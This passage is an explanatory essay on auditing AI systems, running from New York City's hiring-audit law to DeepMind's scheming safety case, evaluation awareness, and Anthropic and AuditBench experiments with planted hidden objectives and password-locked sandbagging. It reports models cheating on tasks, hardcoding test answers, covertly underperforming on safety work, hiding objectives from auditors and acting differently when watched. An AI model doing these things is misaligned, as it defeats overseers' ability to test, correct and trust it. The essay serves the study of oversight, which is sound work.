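A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. DCWP relied on complaints but rarely received any. The Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

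DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving auditors' independence, data and methods. All 32 had published an audit, so the comparison shows how poorly DCWP checked such companies but does not cover those that published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, write that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did.

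DCWP is expanding and changing its approach in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 positions on top of the existing 450 and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. It also lists Local Law 144 among the laws the agency can use against harmful algorithms. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP to handle complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). On October 1 DCWP, the city's Commission on Human Rights and a third agency declared that relying on an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law, as Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports. So far, however, the money has come from other kinds of cases, including the agency's record settlement of $131.5 million with DoorDash in September over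 delivery workers' pay.

### How much of this is due to opacity

Hardly any of the law's problems arise because the models can't be traced. If every employer in the city replaced its software with the three-term credit formula from the first section, adapted for hiring, employers would still decide for themselves whether the score counts for enough to bring them under the law. That depends on what managers do with the score, which no inspection of a model would reveal. The median would still be a poor measure for an employer that interviews only the top scorers. Some applicants would still leave the box for race or sex blank, and 311 would still misroute the calls.

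Opacity starts to matter when an auditor looks for the cause of a disparity, which the law does not require. Suppose the ratio is 0.75 and the breakdown by job does not explain it. If the system used a points formula, the auditor could read that it deducts five points for each year out of work. With a neural network, the auditor would have to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career gap and see whether the score changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) builds a method on similar comparisons that aims to trace a disparity to individual decisions, but warns that a threshold tuned on one set of data transferred poorly to another. Such comparisons still show only how the model behaves, but they come much closer than a ratio to identifying a cause.

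To run such tests, the auditor must be able to query the tool. According to Wright and colleagues, neither employers nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system or its training data. A contract or statute could require vendors to provide that access, even though no statute can make a neural network readable. The city's rules don't require vendors to provide it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor can meet the minimum requirement just by dividing one rate by another.

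### The case for a simple number

Defenders of the law can reply that a modest audit is better than a thorough one that nobody can perform. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, described the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers. A ratio calculated from real applicants' data serves that purpose more directly than a laboratory benchmark. The ratio is also cheap to produce. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline the process. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the vendor does not have to reveal how its product works.

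The law's critics give it some credit. Wright and colleagues call it promising and note that it has created a market for auditors. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, as telling a reporter that "we now know more of the failure points".

This seems a fair defence of the number but not of the system around it, because job seekers cannot use a table they cannot find. The city could improve that system while still auditing only outputs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits. The city could also make every large employer declare whether it uses a hiring tool, which would end null compliance, and make auditors publish ratios for each type of job, with a range that allows for missing data.

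A pass mark would be harder to get right, because a vendor could raise a ratio without fixing the cause of the gap. In the first example, the vendor could lift the ratio for women from 0.75 to 0.81 by having the tool select two more women at random. A low ratio is more useful as grounds for an investigation, in which someone with access to the tool has to find the cause.

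## Google DeepMind's safety case: how much passed tests prove

New York's hiring audits count decisions a tool has already made, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to argue about what the model will do in future, in situations nobody has listed. Companies in industries such as rail and nuclear power make similar claims in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

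In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They argued from test results that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the skills to do severe harm in this way. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published their criticism in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found serious gaps but credited DeepMind with being unusually explicit about how its argument works, which makes the argument a good case for examining how much passed tests can prove.

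### An argument from inability

DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no harmful goals. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had them, because harm of this kind takes two skills. One is stealth, the ability to act against the developer's wishes without anyone noticing. The other is situational awareness, which covers what a model knows about itself and its circumstances and whether it can put that knowledge to use. The argument runs as follows:

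1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. DeepMind left itself some room for error, because the model only has to lack one of the two skills. Suppose DeepMind is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two doubts are unrelated, the chance that the model has both skills is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and DeepMind can be 96% sure that at least one is missing. But a single problem, such as the model underperforming on purpose, could make the results misleading for both skills. In the worst case, the model has either both skills or neither, and DeepMind can be only 80% sure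 that at least one is missing.

DeepMind argued that a model would need that much stealth by comparing it with an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people.

DeepMind used 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills. The tests are proxy tasks, which are artificial tasks meant to require the same skills as the real danger. One stealth test checks whether the model can do something forbidden and conceal it, and another checks whether it can get forbidden content past an automatic monitor. In most of the awareness tests, the model acts on a computer by itself, as an agent, and can finish its task only if it infers that it has to change a configuration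 file. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did badly on the tests.

DeepMind concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. This conclusion covered only use of the model inside the company, and DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months.

### How the reviewers weighed the tests

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Reviewers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then search every link for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the link if correct. The developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Reviewers can also build counter-cases, arguments that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The review took about four person-months, and the team worked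 from documents without running new tests on the model.

For each set of test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. An invented example shows why the likelihood under a false claim matters. Suppose a model without the relevant stealth fails a certain task 90% of the time. If a model with the stealth would fail only 10% of the time, a failure should move someone from 50% to 90% sure that the stealth is missing. But a model with plenty of stealth might still fail because it plans badly or uses its tools clumsily. If it would fail 60% of the time, the same result should move that person only from 50% to 60%.

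Nobody knows the real percentages. The reviewers considered such numbers too subjective to rely on and gave verbal grades instead.

Only two of the five stealth tests, those on concealment and on the automatic monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A long strategy task added little, because a model that plans badly would fail it however stealthy it was. The remaining two gave weak evidence against the claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, although the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

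The eleven awareness tests amount to about three, because nine of them depend on the same insight about a configuration file. With the weak evidence from the example, where one failure raises someone's confidence from 50% to 60%, eleven independent failures would raise it to 99%, but three would raise it only to 77%. The tests also tend to fit into a single session, whereas a model in regular use may build up knowledge of its situation over many sessions.

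The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these skills on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. They call it "unjustified" to treat the results as adequate assurance that the skills are absent.

They point out that a model may fail an awareness test because it does not understand its situation, or because it understands but does not act on that understanding. The model's behavior would look the same in both cases, and DeepMind did not use interpretability methods to look for a difference inside the model.

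### Whether harm requires stealth

The comparison with employees drew a different objection, unrelated to testing. A model with permission to make changes with wide effects might cause serious damage without stealth, as people have. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, a change got past the usual controls without anyone needing to hide it.

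These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents. They count against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram of its argument, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but much less against the claim about scheming that most of the paper defends. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a stronger example. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on positions that a junior trader had hidden from it. He needed some stealth, but it is very unlikely that he was among the most skilled people in the world at it.

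Models are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more code than people have time to review. DeepMind had raised several of these points itself.

How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a piece of research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. By that standard, much is missing. DeepMind did not define severe harm, specify which tools the model could use, or say clearly whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case is stronger as research, because DeepMind listed many of the doubts itself and released the tests for others to use. The company clarified its main claim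 before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review describes no further reply. Barrett and colleagues add that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

The review is encouraging for mandatory audits because outsiders with no special access to the model found overlapping tests, undefined terms and a doubtful premise, mostly by careful reading. But their report came out almost a year after the safety case, which was supposed to hold for about four months. If a law required such reviews before release, reviewers would have to start during development or work much faster.

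### How many clean runs a claim needs

The reviewers also raise an objection that would apply even to a much better set of tests. In industries where a failure could cause severe harm, such as aviation, engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Barrett and colleagues point out that no known method can show this through black-box testing alone.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

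(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

This generalizes the calculation in the first section. The table also shows what each bound would mean for a service with a billion uses a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
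| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test record, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

A model that fails once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day at a billion uses a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are attempts to sabotage the developer's security. At the same rate, a model that handles 10,000 tasks a day inside one company would fail about once every hundred days.

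Three billion runs of ten minutes each would take about 57,000 years of running time. A developer could spread them over 100,000 copies of the model and finish in about seven months, which no aircraft maker could do with test flights. Someone would still have to score the results and, harder yet, come up with enough different tasks, because running one test 3,000 times bounds only how often the model fails that test. What should count as a run is also unclear, since aviation's target is per flight hour, while an agent's task may last from seconds to days.

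### Why more runs may not help

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a model mistakes a fraction q of its test runs for real work and recognises the rest as tests. If it fails in a fraction r of the runs it mistakes for real work and in none of the others, its failure rate over the whole test is q × r. A test with no failures shows that q × r is below about 3/n, so r is below about 3/(n × q).

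With 300 clean runs and a q of 20%, the upper bound on r, the failure rate in real work, is 5% instead of 1%. More clean runs would lower that bound. But if the model recognises every test, q is zero, and no number of clean runs can limit r.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general form of the first section's point about hidden objectives. If a model that follows its developer's rules everywhere and one that follows them only under test conditions behave identically in every test an auditor can run, no number of test results can distinguish them. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when, as here, different answers would produce the same data. In the terms Barrett and colleagues used to weigh evidence, both models are equally likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record should not change anyone's view of which model was tested.

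The result depends on some assumptions:

- The auditor runs a finite set of tests and sees only behaviour.
- Something the model can observe differs, at least on average, between tests and real use.
- The model's behaviour can depend on that difference, and models that behave this way are among the possibilities.

A model that had learned to behave well on inputs resembling familiar tests would create the same problem, even without any intention to deceive.

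Santos-Grueiro showed that such models can exist by training one. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently without that signal. The experiment does not show that models turn out this way when nobody is trying to produce the effect, and an auditor may have good reasons, before running any tests, to think that a particular model did not. The proof means only that those reasons must come from something other than a clean test record. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and establish limits on behaviour under the tested conditions. Stronger conclusions would require information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence from inside the model.

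### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is now common, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case, was already good at it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

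The study asked the models outright whether an interaction was a test. Answering that is easier than noticing a test unprompted, and the models guessed "test" too often. Even so, telling a test from real work is surely part of situational awareness, and DeepMind's tests with configuration files, tools and logs barely measured it. A model can therefore do badly on those tests and still have awareness that would make its other test results hard to trust.

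In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. They found the opposite of the usual fear, which is that a model that notices a test will behave better than it would in real use. The tasks were long ones in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. According to Infobae, a news site that reported the study's figures, the test measured whether models respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

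The models said they suspected they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of attempts in the test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use. Yet all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

This is probably because many of them misidentified the purpose of the test. Some identified it as a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads. Models should ignore planted instructions, so a model that treats a genuine warning as a possible attack may ignore it. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% in attempts where the model identified the right purpose, and 22.8% where it identified the purpose as prompt injection.

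Those figures could have another cause, since a model that understands a task well might both guess its purpose and do the right thing. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming a correct or an incorrect purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that, at least in this test, a model's belief about the purpose affects the result.

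The size of the gap between the test and real use is less certain. The researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. The real warnings may have been easier to respect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores in the test also tended to do better in real use. An auditor could therefore have used the test to compare two models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate for both. That helps a customer choosing between models, but a safety case has to show that a particular model is safe enough.

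### Errors in the other direction

Other experiments fit the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

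peralice cautions that the work is very tentative and took only a couple of days. The figures come from a single task and one change of wording, which peralice chose because it seemed the most telling. The results don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test has no significant effect, because the added line also contains a hint about what the benchmark measures.

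Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports a broader experiment on ten mostly older or smaller models. Researchers in India gave the models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, such as setting sympathy aside. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Monitoring differs from testing, and choosing between two written options is very different from running an agent, but an auditor would face the same difficulty if a model behaved well only under observation.

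These results suggest that auditors cannot correct test results by adjusting them by the same amount for every model. Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the error varies from model to model. It may also depend on the purpose the model infers for the test.

Counting the outputs in which models mention a suspected test also gives only a minimum for how often they recognise tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes their behaviour.

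Hsu and Arnesen's range suggests how much suspicion could weaken an auditor's evidence. Suppose an auditor has 300 clean runs and counts only those in which the model voiced no suspicion. For a model as suspicious as the most suspicious of the six, about 49 runs would remain, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Even 6% may be too low, because the model could have been silently suspicious in some of the 49 runs, and models may be most suspicious of the dangerous-looking situations that the auditor cares about.

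### Building tests from real use

Models recognise tests partly because tests look artificial, so one remedy is to build tests from real work. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers recorded a new model's responses to past conversations before its release. The model showed evaluation awareness about as rarely as models do in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, this method predicted the new rate substantially better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

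Tests can also come from real failures. OpenAI built new evaluations from incidents with an internal model, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

This is the most promising answer to the problem of artificial tests, but the 3/n bound still applies. A hundred thousand conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of three in 100,000. Old conversations also cannot include uses that people think of only once a more capable model is available. Finally, OpenAI notes that one generation of models may accept an environment as realistic and the next may easily identify it as artificial.

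OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get evidence based on real use, because users' conversations are private. A law that requires independent testing could therefore leave the auditor with artificial tests, which models recognise more easily, while the developer keeps the more realistic ones. Lawmakers could solve part of this problem by having the developer replay conversations under the auditor's direction, so that the auditor chooses what to look for while the conversations stay with the developer.

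### What a failed test proves

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that its main use is to find danger, and that it does this well. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had carried out a forbidden task and concealed it as skilfully as the best humans, DeepMind could no longer have argued that the model lacked such stealth, even if the task was artificial and the model had recognised the test. Santos-Grueiro's result concerns models that pass, so it does not weaken this reply.

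A failed safety test usually proves more than a passed one, because a low score on a task can have causes other than inability. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented differently.

The advantage of failed tests is clear for claims about what a model can do, but much less clear for claims about how often it will do it. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models ignored warnings in the test that they would more often have respected in actual use. A regulator who assumed the models would fail as often in use as in the test would have judged all six models too harshly, and might have blocked one that was good enough.

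That is a reason to investigate failures before drawing conclusions from them. An investigator can start from the transcript of a failure and change one detail at a time, as Hsu and Arnesen did when they told the models what the test was for. An investigator has no such starting point when the record is clean. Also, a mistaken delay can end as soon as someone finds the mistake, while some of the harms that a mistaken release might allow are permanent.

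OpenAI has acted on failures of this kind. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was testing its own model, so this was not an audit.

By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but shows more signs of evaluation awareness. If it recognises more of the tests, the same scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

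## Anthropic's auditing experiment: finding a planted hidden objective

If clean test results cannot rule out a hidden objective, auditors may need to see more than test results. It is hard to check whether extra access helps, because nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective they had chosen, then asking four teams of researchers to investigate it.

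### The planted objective

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot may learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues gave their model the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which the researchers repeated in a simplified form on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. The documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to answers that add chocolate to recipes, put a country's population in brackets after its name, recommend films or remind people to vote. Further training then rewarded the model for acting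 on most of the biases. In the last stage, the researchers trained it not to confess its objective when asked questions that had previously made it do so. Hiding the objective also served the objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

To test whether the model had learned a general goal or only a few dozen odd habits, Marks and colleagues held back five of the biases. The model had read about these five but was never rewarded for acting on them. It acted on them anyway, which suggests that it had learned the goal behind the habits. The replica passed the same test, but a version that only imitated high-scoring answers did worse, so a model can learn the habits without fully learning the goal.

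### What the four teams found

The four teams had three days to look for concerning behaviour and its causes. They knew the model had been altered, but not what its objective was or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The successful teams used internal features, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. These methods work well together. For example, if the model adds chocolate to a pasta sauce, an auditor can see which features are active at that point in the answer by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. The auditor can then find the training documents that activate those features most. Those documents describe reward models and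 their biases, and the auditor can test the model for the other biases they mention.

The chocolate, the population figures and the reminders to vote look unrelated in the model's outputs, and its answers to questions did not reveal what connected them. Training against disclosure was very effective in the replica. An automated questioner hardly ever got it to disclose anything about reward models, even when the researchers had told the questioner what to look for.

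### What each kind of access contributed

The experiment is weak evidence that inside access determines whether an audit succeeds. If access had no effect and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure also cannot show which of the two mattered.

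In July 2025 Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a language model that investigates other models by itself. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, and it found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to its successes. The researchers developed the agent using this same game, so it may do worse on a model it was not designed around.

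The data search probably had an unfair advantage, because the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain English. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would be unlikely to contain documents like these.

Questioning can work without any of this if the auditor gets the model to speak as someone other than the assistant. A chat model can also continue raw text or write the user's next message, and concealment training may not cover those cases. Marks and colleagues reported that the model's output contained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's message, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of the assistant. The chance of at least one leak is 91% in 20 samples at the higher rate, and 70% in about 100 samples at the lower one. The auditor still has to recognise the leak, which is much easier for someone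 who already knows the secret.

Neither trick worked on the replica after it was trained not to confess. Asking it directly did not help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training to the replica and to ordinary Llama 3.3, and concluded that simple self-reports were often too error-prone for real audits. Questioning therefore seems to work only when the concealment training has gaps, and a different training run may close them.

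### A lead or a mechanism

The successful teams explained the model's odd behavior by identifying its goal, but they did not work out how its weights turn a request for a recipe into an answer with chocolate in it. The internal features gave them a lead, which they could follow up in the training data and confirm by testing the model's behavior. Anthropic's automated investigator worked similarly. It used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

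The replica came closer to revealing a mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added a population figure, a needless decimal point or a film recommendation, and also when it processed the invented documents. This suggests that these very different habits share an internal cause. But in the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. Activity that accompanies a behaviour also may not cause it. An auditor could test this by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the habits stop. The researchers were not sure that finding the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

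Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite the original experiment as a positive case for mechanistic evidence because the teams with interpretability tools did better. That reads too much into the result, because those teams also had the training data. Seth and Sankarapu propose a more demanding audit than the teams needed to perform, one that combines a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, a test that alters parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

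The teams needed only a lead, because behavioural tests can confirm that an objective is present once an auditor knows what to look for. If the auditor finds no lead, the objective may be absent or the tools may have missed it, so the value of a clean report depends on how often the tools miss an objective that is present.

### AuditBench

An experiment with one planted objective and four teams is too small to estimate how often audits miss a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of cases. The researchers trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model with sample conversations and another with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained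 each version not to confess to the behaviour, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The training against confession worked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in the project's announcement that before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger of the two anti-confession methods, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

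The researchers gave the models to an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each attempt, the investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
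|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with prompts written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the target's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but the developer would have to enable them for an auditor because an ordinary chat window does not offer them. They show why the single-objective experiment is incomplete. For example, when the helper model prompted one target to write users' messages, the target wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then noticed that the target's replies to these users were much kinder than its replies to anyone else.

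Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

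This result counts against the view that auditors need white-box access above all. But it comes from one rather weak investigator, and a stronger model or a human expert might learn more from the same internal features.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without an investigator and checked whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check gave the investigator little help, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

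In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it, which is why handing the work to a helper model made such a difference. Some tools distracted the investigator instead. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions. Petri's summaries helped it find deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but with them it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60 with chat alone.

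The investigator also missed one model's cheating despite a strong hint. When given impossible programming problems, the model wrote code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Regulators who require developers to give auditors certain tools should expect the same problem. Even when a tool has been shown to reveal hidden behaviour, an auditor who has limited time and doesn't know what to look for may not find it.

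AuditBench has since become a common test for new methods. In April, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes any such copy describe its own behaviour. With this add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. That beat the 53% they gave for the next-best tool but is about level with the 58.0% in the revised AuditBench paper. In November, *WaXup* (2026) used a version of AuditBench to test a similar method, which trains models to describe their own learned behaviour.

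Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with the replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The add-on drew out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but the model's output never mentioned the goal of pleasing reward models. A developer who received an audit report with these findings could train away all 16 behaviours and leave the goal in place, and it could then produce new ones.

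### Audits that include innocent models

In the original experiment, every team had the same altered model, so no team could wrongly flag a sound one. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners made that mistake possible in an auditing game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting quirks, such as frequent double negatives.

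In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones as sandbagging. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

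Training on a single correct example made both sandbagging models show their full ability. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That matters a great deal to an auditor who has to accuse someone, though hardly at all to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

Anthropic had better results with models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the company's own release audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. This is encouraging but not decisive, because someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would do as well one time in ten.

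Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the averages and the overall summary obscured these cases. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An audit report that gives only average scores could hide the same evidence from a regulator.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

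Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a goal that develops throughout training may be spread more widely. Auditors who know someone has planted a fault will also keep looking until they find it. An auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop, possibly with a release date approaching and a client who wants a clean report.

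In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the model to hide its fault. A real model may have had no such training and may reveal its fault. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about how to underperform might reveal its plan in that reasoning, while theirs had learned to underperform without needing to reason about it. But they add that a model that adapts to the auditors' attempts could be harder to catch than theirs.

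Automated auditors have found some behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic credits its agent with finding several of the behaviours it reported for Claude 4, including what it calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many unplanted behaviours these audits missed.

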